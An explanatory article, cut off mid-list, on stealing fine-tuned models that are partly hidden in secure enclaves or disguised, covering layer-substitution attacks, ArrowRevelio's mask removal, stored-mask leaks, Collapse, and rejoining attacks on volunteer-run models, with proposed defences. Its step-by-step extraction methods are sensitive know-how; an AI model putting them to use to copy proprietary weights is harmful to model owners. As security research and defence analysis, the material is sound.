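Developers often build the models they ship on phones and laptops by fine-tuning a public base model on private data. If they hide some layers in an enclave, an attacker can download the base model and use its layers in place of the hidden ones. In *No Privacy Left Outside*, Zhang and colleagues tested this attack on five kinds of protection, and it worked almost as well as if the developers had hidden nothing.

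### Why owners don't hide the whole model

An enclave keeps its code and data hidden from everything else on the machine, including the operating system and its administrators. Intel's SGX sets aside part of a single program's memory, AMD's SEV protects an entire virtual machine, and Arm's TrustZone runs a separate system next to the normal one. *Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model is usually loaded into an enclave. The enclave sends the owner's server a signed report that identifies the software it is running. If the report is correct, the server sends back a key, which the enclave uses to decrypt the model in its own memory.

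An enclave on a phone or laptop has little memory and can't use the graphics card, so running an entire network inside it can take up to 50 times as long. Designers therefore put a small part of the network in the enclave and run the rest on the graphics card, where the device's owner can read it.

Some newer graphics cards can protect their own memory, which removes much of the reason to divide a model in a data centre. They have changed less for ordinary users. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *TEESlice*, put the price of an H100, which has this feature, at about $30,000 in June 2024, over 15 times that of the RTX 4090, a consumer card without it. In late 2025, Mao and colleagues found that most such hardware was still meant for cloud servers. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, also mention its limited availability.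 An owner can hide the whole model if customers have protected cards, but an owner who sells a phone app still has to choose between dividing the model and running it slowly.

### Five ways to choose what to hide

Zhang and colleagues reviewed 15 designs published between 2018 and 2023. Ten fitted the case where the device's owner wants to steal the model. These ten fall into five groups by what they hide: the last layers, the first layers, the largest weights, randomly chosen layers in between, or the non-linear steps. Designs in the last group leave the other weights outside the enclave, disguised.

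The researchers attacked one design from each group. Their attacker receives only labels, and the number of queries is below 1% of the size of the training set, which means fewer than 500 pictures for CIFAR-10. The attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Download a public model with the same or an equivalent architecture.
2. Copy the victim's exposed weights into it, so that only the hidden positions still have public weights.
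3. Train the result on the queries and the victim's answers.

The black-box attacker makes the same queries and also starts from a public model, but has no exposed weights to copy.

The tests used three types of image classifier (AlexNet, ResNet and VGG) and four datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL10 (photographs in ten categories) and UTKFace (faces). The table shows the accuracy of the models stolen from ResNet18.

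| In the enclave | Design | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL10 | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 95.9% | 81.6% | 87.5% | 90.8% |
| Last layer | DarkneTZ | 87.6% | 70.1% | 86.0% | 85.7% |
| First four layers | Serdab | 93.9% | 78.0% | 85.1% | 84.7% |
| Largest 1% of weights | Magnitude | 89.9% | 74.8% | 77.1% | 65.0% |
| Random 20% of layers | SOTER | 92.6% | 79.3% | 80.8% | 76.4% |
| Non-linear steps | ShadowNet | 91.6% | 78.5% | 84.4% | 89.4% |
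| Everything | – | 19.9% | 15.4% | 21.7% | 45.4% |

Li and colleagues, a team that includes most of the original researchers, later published results for five networks, covering 20 combinations of network and dataset. Attacks on the five designs averaged 3.85 to 4.56 times the baseline accuracy, compared with 4.57 times when the enclave held nothing.

These ratios depend on a rather weak baseline. Random guessing gets 10% of CIFAR-10 right, so an attacker who starts from a good public model and reaches only 20% accuracy gains little from it. A better black-box attack would lower the ratios, but it wouldn't change how close most of the stolen models came to the original.

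Attackers could also use the exposed weights to infer whether a picture had been in the private training set. They were right about 58 to 68% of the time, depending on the design, compared with 50% for guessing.

### How much has to be hidden

An owner could respond by moving more of the network into the enclave. Zhang and colleagues increased the hidden part until the stolen model was no better than the black-box one, and measured what share of the network's computation then took place in the enclave. They left out ShadowNet, which has no such setting. These are the averages from the later, larger set of tests:

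| Hidden first | Share of computation needed | Cases that needed everything |
|---|---|---|
| Last layers | 83% | 12 of 20 |
| First layers | 94% | 17 of 20 |
| Largest weights | 82% | 9 of 20 |
| Random layers | 97% | 17 of 20 |

The true figures for the largest weights and the random layers may be somewhat lower, because the tests went straight from hiding 90% to hiding everything.

At these levels, dividing the model saves little time. The researchers estimate that an enclave is about 30 times slower than a graphics card. If 90% of the computation runs in the enclave, the network takes about 27 times as long as it would without protection, compared with 30 times if all the computation runs there.

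The necessary share is also hard to predict. On UTKFace, when the enclave held the largest weights, ResNet34 needed only 5% of its computation in the enclave, ResNet18 needed 61%, and VGG16 needed all of it. An owner would have to run the attack on each new model to find a safe setting, and a better attack could make that setting unsafe.

### Why public layers fit the gaps

The black-box attacker used public weights in every layer and reached 20% on CIFAR-10, while the attacker facing Serdab used them in only the first four layers and reached 94%. Most of the stolen model's task-specific information must therefore have come from the exposed layers, which the owner had fine-tuned, and the public layers only had to work well enough with them.

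They can do so because fine-tuning usually changes weights very little, as in the LoRA versions of Mistral-7B that Horwitz and colleagues studied. The public version of a hidden layer therefore produces similar output to the hidden layer, and the exposed layers after it receive roughly their usual activations. A few hundred labelled pictures can be enough to correct the remaining mismatch. The attacks on SOLID started from random weights instead.

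Zhang and colleagues trace the weakness to owners training the model before dividing it, but they did not measure how far the weights moved in their networks. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that fine-tuned weights stay close to the base. The attack in that paper relies on the columns of fine-tuned matrices still pointing in directions correlated with those in the public model.

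The last layer is an exception because a public classifier usually sorts pictures into different categories, so the attacker has to train a new one. But in ResNet18, this layer has only about 5,000 weights for ten categories. Hiding it lowered the stolen model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 96% to 88%.

### Training only what the enclave will hold

Zhang and colleagues propose TEESlice, a design in which the owner decides what to expose before training. The weights outside the enclave come from a public model and never change. Everything the model learns from private data goes into small additional pieces, called slices, which stay in the enclave.

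The owner prepares the model in three steps:

1. Add slices that connect nearby layers of the public model. Each slice is 18 times smaller than the public layer it accompanies.
2. Train the slices on private data, together with a number for each slice that scales its output.
3. Remove the slices with the smallest numbers and retrain. Repeat this as long as accuracy stays within 1% of that of an ordinary fine-tuned model.

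When the model runs, the graphics card handles the public layers' matrix multiplications, and the enclave handles the slices and the non-linear steps. The attacker already knows the public weights and could use the activations to work out the slices' weights, so the enclave masks the activations as SLIP's server does.

The enclave also has to check the results, since an attacker could alter them slightly and learn about the slices from how the enclave responds. Repeating the whole multiplication would be too slow. For a layer with the matrix $W$, the enclave instead picks a random vector $s$, computes $Ws$ in advance and checks that

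$$(h^\top W)\,s = h^\top (Ws),$$

where $h$ is the input to the layer and $h^\top W$ is the result from the graphics card. Each side now takes only one multiplication per entry of a vector. A wrong result is very unlikely to pass as long as the attacker doesn't know $s$.

The main argument for TEESlice's security is that the exposed weights contain nothing private. Anyone can download them, so reading them on the device reveals only which public model the owner chose. The number and positions of the slices could still reveal a little, because the pruning depends on private data. The attacker in the tests knew both.

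In the 20 cases that Li and colleagues report, models stolen from TEESlice were on average 1.32 times as accurate as those stolen from a fully hidden model, the black-box baseline. The ratio was far higher for the other designs. The model stolen from TEESlice beat the baseline in 15 cases, and for VGG16 on CIFAR-10 it reached 31% compared with 15%. The difference probably comes from the architecture, since the attacker on TEESlice trained a copy of the public model with slices and the black-box attacker trained the victim's original network. In another test, with 50 to 30,000 queries, the researchers found no statistically significant difference between TEESlice and a fully hidden model.

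They also tried BART, a language model, on three text classification tasks. The stolen models averaged 55.5% with TEESlice, 56.1% with everything hidden and 81.5% with everything exposed.

### What TEESlice asks of the owner

In TEESlice, the slices and other protected steps accounted for 3.4% of the computation on average, with a range from 0.3% to 12.5%. Zhang and colleagues measured the speed on a desktop computer with an SGX enclave and a GTX 1080 graphics card. They take 30 pictures per second as the minimum for real-time use.

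| Pictures per second | Whole model in the enclave | TEESlice | No protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 6.6 | 41–86 | 495 |
| ResNet18 | 7.7 | 47–65 | 289 |
| VGG16 | 1.6 | 42–73 | 103 |

TEESlice is fast enough, but it leaves much of the graphics card's capacity unused. The card's calculations took only 3% of the running time. The slices took 40%, moving data in and out of the enclave took 36%, and the non-linear steps took 21%.

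These speeds don't include preparing the masks. As in SLIP, each mask requires as much work in advance as running the layer. If the owner's server does this work, it has to send the results to the device. Storing a few masks and mixing them in random proportions would take less work, but Saini and colleagues showed that this is unsafe. With ten stored masks, every mixture lies in the same ten-dimensional space. An attacker who collects enough masked activations can identify that space and ignore whatever lies in it, which leaves most of the information unmasked. They demonstrated the weakness on other designs, but it would also apply to TEESlice if an owner took this shortcut.

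Accuracy fell by only 0.34% on average, not counting AlexNet, which gained accuracy because TEESlice replaced it with a better public network. But on CIFAR-100, ResNet18 fell from 79.9% to 76.8% and ResNet34 from 81.0% to 76.5%, well over the 1% loss that the pruning procedure is meant to allow. Still, spreading slices through the network works much better than adding private weights only at the end. eNNclave, an earlier design that combines public early layers with a private last layer, lost 34% on average.

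TEESlice can't protect a model that the owner has already fine-tuned in the usual way. The owner has to go back to the public model and train the slices, which took as long as ordinary fine-tuning in the tests. TEESlice also requires a public model that is good enough to need only small additions. A company that trained its own model from scratch has no such public model, and publishing its base model would give away most of what it wanted to protect.

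### Language models and newer designs

Language models seem well suited to this approach, because LoRA already keeps what it learns separate from the public weights. Li and colleagues keep LoRA's corrections in the enclave and prune those with the smallest weights. Attention is harder to divide. It multiplies two sets of activations, $q$ and $k$, with each other, and masking both gives

$$(q + r_q)(k + r_k) = qk + q\,r_k + r_q k + r_q r_k.$$

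The enclave can compute only the last term in advance. The two before it depend on the user's text, and computing them takes at least as much work as computing $qk$ directly.

Li and colleagues therefore replace some of the attention steps with simpler ones that only multiply activations by fixed weights, and training determines which steps to replace. They report that the result is as secure as hiding the whole language model. However, the graphics card has to hold the replacements' weights. If the owner trains those weights on private data, private weights are outside the enclave again, which the design was supposed to prevent.

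*Amulet* instead has the enclave disguise all the weights once and store them outside. It exchanges data with the enclave only twice per query, to disguise the input and restore the output, whereas TEESlice does so at every layer. Mao and colleagues report that protected models from ResNet18 to GPT-2 take 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as unprotected ones, but run 8 to 9 times faster than inside an enclave. They also offer a proof that the disguised weights reveal nothing about the originals. Unlike TEESlice, Amulet can protect a finished model, but its security depends entirely on the disguise because all the private weights are outside the enclave.

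*TensorShield* (2025) returns to hiding only the parts of a network that matter most. Like Zhang and colleagues, it assumes that the attacker's queries amount to at most 1% of the training data. This assumption favors the defense, since an attacker with the model on their own device can query it continuously. Mao and colleagues allow any number of queries.

The evidence for TEESlice and Amulet comes from their designers. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review, describes TEESlice as giving black-box-level protection, but no other group appears to have published an attack on either design. In *SoK*, a broader survey of AI on mobile devices, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) conclude that existing defences are still partial and involve considerable trade-offs in security, speed or ease of use.

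## Disguised weights outside an enclave

Amulet is one of several designs that disguise every large matrix and store it outside the enclave. The graphics card multiplies activations by the disguised weights, and the enclave corrects the results with a secret key. The owner no longer has to choose which layers to hide, but anyone who controls the device can copy all the disguised weights.

The safest disguise would add an independent random number to every weight, but Zhou and colleagues explain that this is impractical. To correct the results, the enclave would have to multiply the activations by the full matrix of random numbers, which is as much work as running the layer itself. Designers therefore use disguises with much simpler keys, and attackers look for properties of the weights that these disguises leave unchanged.

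### Scaling and reordering

The weights that enter one neuron form a vector. A layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs has 768 vectors of 768 numbers each. A simple disguise multiplies each vector by its own secret positive number and then shuffles the vectors. To recover the correct results from the card's output, the enclave only has to restore the original order and divide each result by its secret number.

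Neither change affects a vector's direction, meaning the proportions among its numbers. Take a layer with three vectors, which the owner fine-tuned from a public base model:

| Vector | Public base | Fine-tuned (secret) | Scale (secret) | Exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4.1, 0.9, 2.1) | (4, 1, 2) | 2 | (8, 2, 4) |
| B | (1.1, 2.9, 1.1) | (1, 3, 1) | 3 | (3, 9, 3) |
| C | (−4.9, −4.1, 3.1) | (−5, −4, 3) | 2 | (−10, −8, 6) |

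The attacker sees the exposed vectors in a random order but can match each one to a public vector by cosine similarity, which ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones. The exposed vector (3, 9, 3) has a similarity of 0.999 with the public B, 0.57 with A and −0.60 with C, so it is almost certainly the fine-tuned version of B. In a real layer the right match stands out even more, because two unrelated vectors of 768 numbers typically have a similarity within about 0.04 of zero.

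Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) used this observation in *Game of Arrows* to build an attack called ArrowMatch. It undoes the shuffle by comparing the vectors' directions with those in the public model, then uses the protected model's answers to work out the vectors' lengths. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) report in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* that five widely adopted schemes had this weakness.

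### ArrowCloak's shared mask

To hide the directions, Wang and colleagues proposed ArrowCloak. The enclave first combines the layer's own vectors $w_j$, with secret coefficients $k_j$, into a single mask vector:

$$v = \sum_j k_j w_j.$$

It then scales each vector and adds a different multiple of the mask:

$$\bar w_i = p_i w_i + q_i v.$$

Finally it shuffles the results. The numbers $p_i$ and $q_i$, the mask and the order of the vectors all stay in the enclave.

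In the example, let every $k_j$ be 1. The mask is then A + B + C = (0, 0, 6), and the exposed vectors become:

| Vector | Disguise | Exposed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2A + 5v | (8, 2, 34) |
| B | 3B + 10v | (3, 9, 63) |
| C | 2C + 7v | (−10, −8, 48) |

All three now point within 15 degrees of the mask. The exposed version of B is more similar to the public A (0.51) than to the public B (0.47), so ArrowMatch would wrongly pair it with A. Liu and colleagues report that in real models, ArrowCloak reduced ArrowMatch's performance to nearly the black-box baseline.

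The enclave can correct the results with little arithmetic because all the vectors have the same mask. For the input (1, 1, 1), the secret vector A should give 7, but the card returns 8 + 2 + 34 = 44. The enclave multiplies the input by the mask to get 6, then subtracts 5 × 6 from 44 and divides by 2 to get 7. It can use the same 6 to correct B and C. In BERT-base, these corrections take 0.2% of the arithmetic needed to run the protected matrices inside the enclave.

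### How ArrowRevelio removes the mask

In August 2026, Liu and colleagues published ArrowRevelio, an attack that exploits the shared mask. In the example, the mask changes only the third number of each vector. Without that number, the exposed vectors are (8, 2), (3, 9) and (−10, −8). They point in almost the same directions as the public vectors (4.1, 0.9), (1.1, 2.9) and (−4.9, −4.1).

A real mask doesn't lie along a single coordinate axis, so the attacker has to find its direction. To do this, the attacker subtracts the average of the exposed vectors from each one and applies a singular value decomposition. The largest component gives the direction in which the vectors vary most. This is very nearly the direction of the mask, because the mask terms all vary along one line while ordinary weights vary in many directions.

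The bound that Liu and colleagues prove for the angle $\theta$ between the estimated and true directions is

$$\sin^2\theta \le \frac{2\delta}{\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the mask's pattern and $\delta$ is the strength of everything else. In the three classifiers they measured, $\delta/\lambda$ was below 0.0006 in every layer, which limits the angle to about 2 degrees. The actual error was at most 0.032 degrees.

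ArrowCloak can't easily avoid this by using a weaker mask, because the mask term has to be about as long as a vector to change that vector's direction substantially. If the weights are spread evenly over 768 directions, mask terms of that length make the vectors vary hundreds of times more along the mask than along any other direction, and longer masks are even easier to find.

After removing the mask's direction from both the exposed and the public vectors, ArrowRevelio looks for the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity. It then fits a scale $p$ and a mask amount $b$ for each pair:

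$$\text{exposed} \approx p \cdot \text{public} + b\,\hat u,$$

where $\hat u$ is the estimated direction. Subtracting $b\,\hat u$ from the exposed vector and dividing by $p$ gives an estimate of the secret one.

For A, this produces (4.07, 1.02, 2.10), while the true values are (4, 1, 2). The first two numbers are in exactly the same 4-to-1 ratio as the fine-tuned weights. The third is the public model's value, because the fit can't determine how much of the 34 came from the mask. In a real layer, the attacker can't recover the fine-tuning change along one direction out of hundreds, which rarely matters.

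### What the attack recovered

Liu and colleagues tested six protected models. A correspondence is correct if the attack pairs an exposed vector with the right public one.

| Model and task | Correct correspondences | Original's score | Recovered model's score | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, pictures in 100 categories | 99.95% | 92.4% | 90.8% | 94.39% |
| BERT-base, sentiment of film reviews | 100% | 91.6% | 91.9% | 99.54% |
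| GPT-2, sentiment of film reviews | 100% | 90.8% | 91.1% | 97.94% |
| ViT, outlining polyps in medical images | 99.92% | 89.6% | 87.6% | 98.35% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, jewellery | 100% | – | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, emoji | 100% | – | – | – |

The scores are accuracies, except for the polyp model, where they measure how well the outlined areas overlap with the correct ones.

The image generators show that correct correspondences don't guarantee identical output. With the same prompts and random seeds, a typical pixel differed by about 12% of the full brightness range for jewellery and 19% for emoji. The recovered emoji kept the main subject but differed in details such as accessories and backgrounds. Liu and colleagues suggest that small errors in the weights accumulate over the many steps of image generation.

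The attack used no queries or training data and took about 12 seconds for BERT-base, but it needs the public model the owner started from. When Liu and colleagues tried it on GPT-2 with an independently trained public model of the same architecture instead, only 0.09% of the correspondences were correct, no better than random pairing. The resulting classifier was right 52% of the time on a test with two possible answers. An attacker who doesn't know which model the owner started from can try several candidates, because the similarities stand out clearly only for the right one.

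### More mask directions

An owner could add several mask directions instead of one, and the number of directions is called the mask's rank. Liu and colleagues tested this on BERT-base, whose masks lie in a 768-dimensional space. The last column compares the enclave's correction work with the work of running the protected matrices entirely inside the enclave.

| Mask rank | Correct correspondences | Agreement with the original | Correction work |
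|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.54% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 100% | 95.53% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 100% | 90.02% | 25% |
| 256 | 100% | 74.43% | 50% |
| 512 | 99.98% | 48.05% | 100% |

The attack found the correct rank each time and could still match almost every vector, because even rank 512 leaves 256 unmasked directions to compare. The recovered model got worse because the attack uses the public model's values in every masked direction. At rank 512, the recovered model therefore keeps the fine-tuned weights in only a third of the directions, and it agrees with the original about as often as random guessing would.

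By then the owner has gained nothing from using the graphics card, since the corrections take as much arithmetic as the protected multiplications themselves. Lower ranks need less arithmetic but leave the attacker with a useful model. The agreement figures come from an attack that does no training. An attacker who knows nearly all the correspondences could continue training on a few labelled examples, so a rank of 256 or 512 may protect less than it appears to in the table.

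### The appeal to learning with errors

The argument for ArrowCloak's security was that recovering the weights amounts to solving learning with errors (LWE), a problem on which many cryptographic systems rely. An LWE puzzle consists of equations such as

$$17 s_1 + 42 s_2 + e = 60 \pmod{101}.$$

The coefficients 17 and 42 are random and public, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are secret, and $e$ is a small error that varies between equations. Here the secrets are 3 and 5 and the error is 1. Two suitable equations would reveal both secrets if there were no errors. Cryptographers believe that the problem is too hard for any computer when there are errors and hundreds of secrets.

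ArrowCloak's weights satisfy an equation that looks similar:

$$W_{\text{public}} = W_{\text{exposed}}\, T + (W_{\text{public}} - W_{\text{secret}}).$$

The matrix $T$, which undoes the disguise, corresponds to the secret in learning with errors (LWE), and the changes made by fine-tuning correspond to the errors. Liu and colleagues explain why this resemblance doesn't make ArrowCloak as hard to break as LWE.

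A proof would have to show that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve LWE, just as Krawczyk showed that breaking his secret-sharing scheme would mean breaking the cipher. ArrowCloak instead rewrites its problem in the notation of LWE. Easy problems can be written in that notation too. For example, ordinary least squares can solve the equations under mild conditions if they don't use remainders.

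The conversion to whole numbers is also wrong. If the owner multiplies every number by 100 and rounds it, 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 becomes 50 × 40 = 20, but 50 × 40 is 2,000. Taking remainders doesn't correct the extra factor of 100.

LWE also requires the coefficients to be uniformly random and the errors to be independent of them. In ArrowCloak, the exposed weights and the supposed errors both depend on the same fine-tuned weights.

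Part of the original argument was that fine-tuning changes follow a bell curve, as LWE errors often do. Liu and colleagues found this in all 73 layers of BERT-base but in only one of 48 layers of the picture classifier. The distribution made no difference to the attack, which worked best on BERT-base. When they drew an artificial model's fine-tuning changes from a bell curve, the attack still recovered 99.9% of the correspondences.

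Liu and colleagues mention one other public critique, the July 2026 preprint *MOSAIC*, which identified a flaw in the LWE argument but didn't try to recover any weights.

### Masks from a small fixed set

ArrowMatch and ArrowRevelio can't match anything if the owner trained the model from scratch and never published a base. The attack that Saini and colleagues published in February 2026 needs no public model. It exploits a shortcut, mixing a few stored masks, that would also be unsafe in TEESlice. Some designs rely on masked activations to keep the order of the weights secret.

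TransLinkGuard, for example, shuffles the weights so that neighbouring layers no longer fit together. The enclave puts the activations into the order that the next matrix needs, then adds a random mask before sending them back to the card. Otherwise, anyone with access to the card could work out the secret order by comparing the activations before and after this step.

Preparing a new mask takes as much arithmetic as the layer itself, as in SLIP and TEESlice. Saini and colleagues measured the time to the first token of the answer for LLaMA-3 8B with a 128-token prompt. It was 187 seconds with new masks and 3.6 seconds when the enclave stored a few masks with their effects and mixed them in random proportions.

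A small example shows how the shortcut gives away the order. Suppose the enclave stores the masks (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1). Mixing them in the proportions $\alpha$ and $\beta$ gives

$$\alpha(1, 0, 2) + \beta(0, 1, 1) = (\alpha,\ \beta,\ 2\alpha + \beta).$$

The third number is always twice the first plus the second. The mask therefore has no effect on the quantity

$$t = z_3 - 2z_1 - z_2,$$

where $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$ are the masked activations. Take the activations (5, 7, 4) and the proportions 10 and 20. The card sees (15, 27, 44), for which $t$ is −13, the same as for (5, 7, 4) without a mask.

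This is enough to reveal the secret order. An activation of 1 changes $t$ by −2 in the first position, by −1 in the second and by 1 in the third. An attacker who knows what went into the enclave can tell from $t$ where the enclave put it. Arithmetic modulo a prime doesn't prevent this, because the same relation holds there.

With $K$ stored masks and activations of length $d$, there are $d - K$ independent quantities like $t$. LLaMA-3 8B has 14,336 activations at this point in each layer, so ten stored masks leave 14,326 of these quantities unprotected. The attacker finds them by collecting samples of the mixtures. In the tests, the attack succeeded if and only if it had at least $K$ samples.

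Saini and colleagues estimated how long it takes to recover the secret order in one layer when the enclave stores ten masks:

| Model | Activations at this point | Time for one layer |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B | 14,336 | 6.2 minutes |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21,504 | 14.3 minutes |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 28,672 | 25.4 minutes |
| LLaMA-3.1 405B | 53,248 | 100.7 minutes |

The program ran on a single processor thread. At this rate, the 32 layers of LLaMA-3 8B would take a little over three hours, and the 126 layers of the largest model would take almost nine days. Each layer also has a second, shorter order to recover. Spreading the calculations over many processors would reduce the time considerably.

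Saini and colleagues report a complete reconstruction only for LLaMA-3 8B. The stolen copy had the same 82.34% accuracy as the original on the GSM8K mathematics test. It also ran without the enclave, at 240 tokens per second instead of 18.

This attack requires the enclave to process activations that the attacker chose, so observation alone is not enough. The tests used a simulation of TransLinkGuard with stored masks. Saini and colleagues argue that a fast version of the design would need stored masks, but an owner who accepted the delay of generating new ones could avoid the attack.

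Mixing a random selection of the stored masks doesn't help, since the mixtures stay in the space those masks span. Storing more masks only slows the attack in proportion to their number. An enclave with 128 MB of memory has room for at most 56 masks per layer for LLaMA-3 8B. To protect every quantity, the enclave would need as many masks as there are activations, and the stored table would then be larger than the weight matrix.

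The same flaw defeats the checks that Soter and TSQP use to detect a graphics card that returns falsified results. They mix test inputs with known answers into the real data, but build all the tests from a few stored ones. An attacker can recognise the tests, answer them correctly and alter the other results.

### One formula for many disguises

Xiong, Sun and colleagues, in *LoRO*, also found a statistical weakness in earlier disguises and proposed a low-rank mask instead. This became a familiar pattern, in which each new design fixed the flaw that the latest attack had used. In September 2026, Zhou and colleagues looked for a weakness that the designs have in common. They showed that the disguises in seven published schemes are all special cases of one formula:

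$$W_{\text{exposed}} = (W + S + L)\,D\,\Pi.$$

| Part | What it does | Schemes that use it |
|---|---|---|
| $S$ | Changes a small number of weights | NNSplitter, Magnitude |
| $L$ | Adds a mask of low rank | LoRO, ArrowCloak |
| $D$ | Scales each vector | Soter, TSQP, ArrowCloak |
| $\Pi$ | Reorders the vectors | TransLinkGuard, ArrowCloak |

Combining these disguises in any order gives another disguise of the same form. For example, two scalings in a row are equivalent to one, and two low-rank masks add up to one mask of somewhat higher rank. Stacking more of these steps therefore doesn't create a new kind of protection.

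These disguises all leave much of each vector's direction intact. Scaling and reordering never mix two vectors, $S$ changes too few numbers to turn a vector far, and $L$ affects only a few directions. Zhou and colleagues built an attack called Collapse that exploits this shared weakness.

Collapse compares several disguised versions of the same weights. Attackers can obtain these because many enclaves change their keys regularly to stop attackers from gathering information about any one key. Suppose an attacker takes 32 vectors from each of two versions, whose masks each have rank two. If both sets come from the same 32 original vectors, the 64 exposed vectors span only 36 dimensions, 32 for the originals and two for each mask. If the sets had no originals in common, they would span 64. The attack can therefore count dimensions to work out which vectors belong together before it uses the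 public model.

Different masks also hide different parts of the weights. In the earlier example, the mask hid the third number of A but revealed that the first two were in the ratio 4 to 1. If the enclave switched to a mask along the first axis, the new version would reveal that the second and third numbers were in the ratio 1 to 2. Together, the two ratios give the complete direction, 4:1:2, including the part for which ArrowRevelio had to use the public model's value. Collapse uses four versions to remove the masks, then matches the vectors to the public model and fine-tunes the result with at most 1% of the original amount of training data.

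Zhou and colleagues conclude that changing the keys more often can make the weights easier to steal. Refreshing the shares helps in Shamir's scheme because too few shares reveal nothing about the secret. Here, each new disguised copy gives the attacker more information about the same weights. This could also undermine the rank-512 version of ArrowCloak. Each copy leaves 256 of 768 directions unmasked, so three copies with independent masks could expose all 768, although neither Liu and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues tested this.

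Zhou and colleagues tried Collapse on ten combinations of model and task, using BERT-base, an image classifier and two small Qwen2.5 language models. They ran each test once.

| What the attacker uses | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No exposed weights (black-box baseline) | 62.5% |
| Weights disguised by ArrowCloak, with Collapse | 90.3% |
| Weights disguised by all four parts together, with Collapse | 90.0% |
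| The original weights, without a disguise | 91.1% |

The black-box baseline looks too low. On the film-review test, one of the Qwen models reached only 51%, barely better than guessing, after training on about 670 labelled sentences. A more careful attacker would probably do better without any weights, so the table may exaggerate how much the exposed weights helped. But it shows that these disguises gave almost no more protection than leaving the original weights exposed.

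### Mixing the vectors

Zhou and colleagues propose a repair that mixes the vectors with one another. The card might receive A + B = (5, 4, 3) and 2A + 3B = (11, 11, 7) instead of A and B. Neither is a disguised copy of a single public vector, but the enclave can still separate the results with a few additions and multiplications.

Mixing pairs of vectors would probably not be enough. A layer with 768 vectors has 294,528 possible pairs, so a computer could check which pair of public vectors best explains each exposed one. The repair therefore mixes the rows of the matrix as well as its columns:

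$$W_{\text{exposed}} = M_X^{-1}\,(W + S + L)\,M_W.$$

The matrix $M_W$ mixes the vectors, and $M_X^{-1}$ mixes the numbers within each vector. The enclave applies $M_X$ to the activations before sending them, which cancels $M_X^{-1}$. Both matrices are mostly zeros, so applying them takes little computation. In a prototype, one block of BERT-base took 903 milliseconds with the repair and 923 with ArrowCloak.

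Against the repaired disguise, Collapse produced models with an average accuracy of 62.2%, about the same as the black-box baseline. Individual results ranged from 0.78 to 1.31 times the baseline. The low ratios are weak evidence of security, because Collapse was evidently using the exposed weights badly. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the stolen BERT-base was right 36% of the time, while an attacker who ignored the exposed weights reached 46%. An attack designed for the new disguise might make good use of the weights.

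Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't adapt Collapse to the repair, and they don't claim that the repair is secure in general. Their paper reports no test by another group. An attacker would have a lot of information. For a layer with 768 inputs and outputs, each mixing matrix in the tested version has only about 1,500 nonzero entries, while the attacker sees almost 590,000 exposed weights and can estimate the originals from the public model. The difficulty is finding out which rows and columns the enclave mixed. Zhou and colleagues point out that this can be easy if the design doesn't choose them at random. GroupCover, an earlier scheme, mixes vectors according to the distances between them, so an attacker may be able to guess the groups from the public model.

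In *SLIM*, Wang, Guan and colleagues also criticize existing disguises. They consider the fast ones insecure, and find that those with security guarantees lose much of their speed because the card and the enclave exchange data so often. They propose another scheme to overcome this trade-off.

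## Shards that are changed at intervals

In the enclave designs, a trusted part of the machine undoes the disguise. Strangers who run a model together over the internet have no such part, so each holds an undisguised shard, and anyone who joins often enough can collect them all. Long and colleagues try to prevent this by changing the shards at intervals, so that shards from different times don't fit together.

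### Running a model with strangers

*Petals* (Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022) introduced a system that lets volunteers run a large language model together. Its main example is BLOOM, a public model with 176 billion weights. BLOOM takes up 352 GB, which would fill 44 graphics cards with 8 GB of memory each, or 22 if the volunteers store each weight in 8 bits.

Each volunteer's server holds several consecutive layers. The user's computer converts the prompt into activations and sends them to the first server in a chain. Each server runs its layers and passes on the results, and the user's computer turns the last server's results into the next token. With 14 servers in Europe and North America, the system produced about 0.8 tokens per second.

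In Petals, a new server takes the consecutive layers where the network is slowest, and servers switch to other layers when volunteers leave. *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023) describes a test in which most of the servers held seven of BLOOM's 70 layers each. The owner of one of these servers could copy all the layers by joining ten times and taking different layers each time. This does no harm in Petals, because the models are already public.

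People can also train models this way. Long and colleagues mention a public training run of a model with 7.5 billion weights. Long argues that unpaid volunteers can't match the computing power of large companies, so participants would have to earn a share of the model's income. But anyone with a copy could undercut them by running it more cheaply in a single data centre.

### Collecting every shard by rejoining

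Long and colleagues call the block of layers on one computer a stage. Suppose a model has $S$ stages, $R$ computers run identical copies of each stage, and an attacker controls a fraction $p$ of all the computers. The network assigns computers to stages at random. The attacker has too few computers to hold every stage at once, but can leave and rejoin under new names until they have been assigned each stage at least once. The paper calls this a piecewise Sybil attack, after the Sybil attack, in which one person poses as many.

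The probability of having collected every stage after $T$ rounds is

$$\left[1 - (1-p)^{RT}\right]^S \approx (pRT)^S.$$

The approximation on the right works only while $pRT$ is far below one. If an attacker controls one computer in a thousand and the model has 20 stages with ten copies of each, the exact formula gives an 87% chance of collecting the whole model after 500 rounds. After a million rounds, the exact probability is almost 1, but the approximation gives $10^{80}$, which is meaningless as a probability.

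### A random matrix and its inverse

Long and colleagues, who work at Pluralis Research, presented their defence at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 and posted the paper online in May 2026. They call a model protected this way an Unextractable Protocol Model. At the end of each round, the two servers on either side of a boundary do the following:

1. The first server draws a random matrix $M$ that has an inverse, and sends both to the second.
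2. The first server multiplies its last weight matrix $V$ by $M$, and the second multiplies $M^{-1}$ by its first weight matrix $U$.
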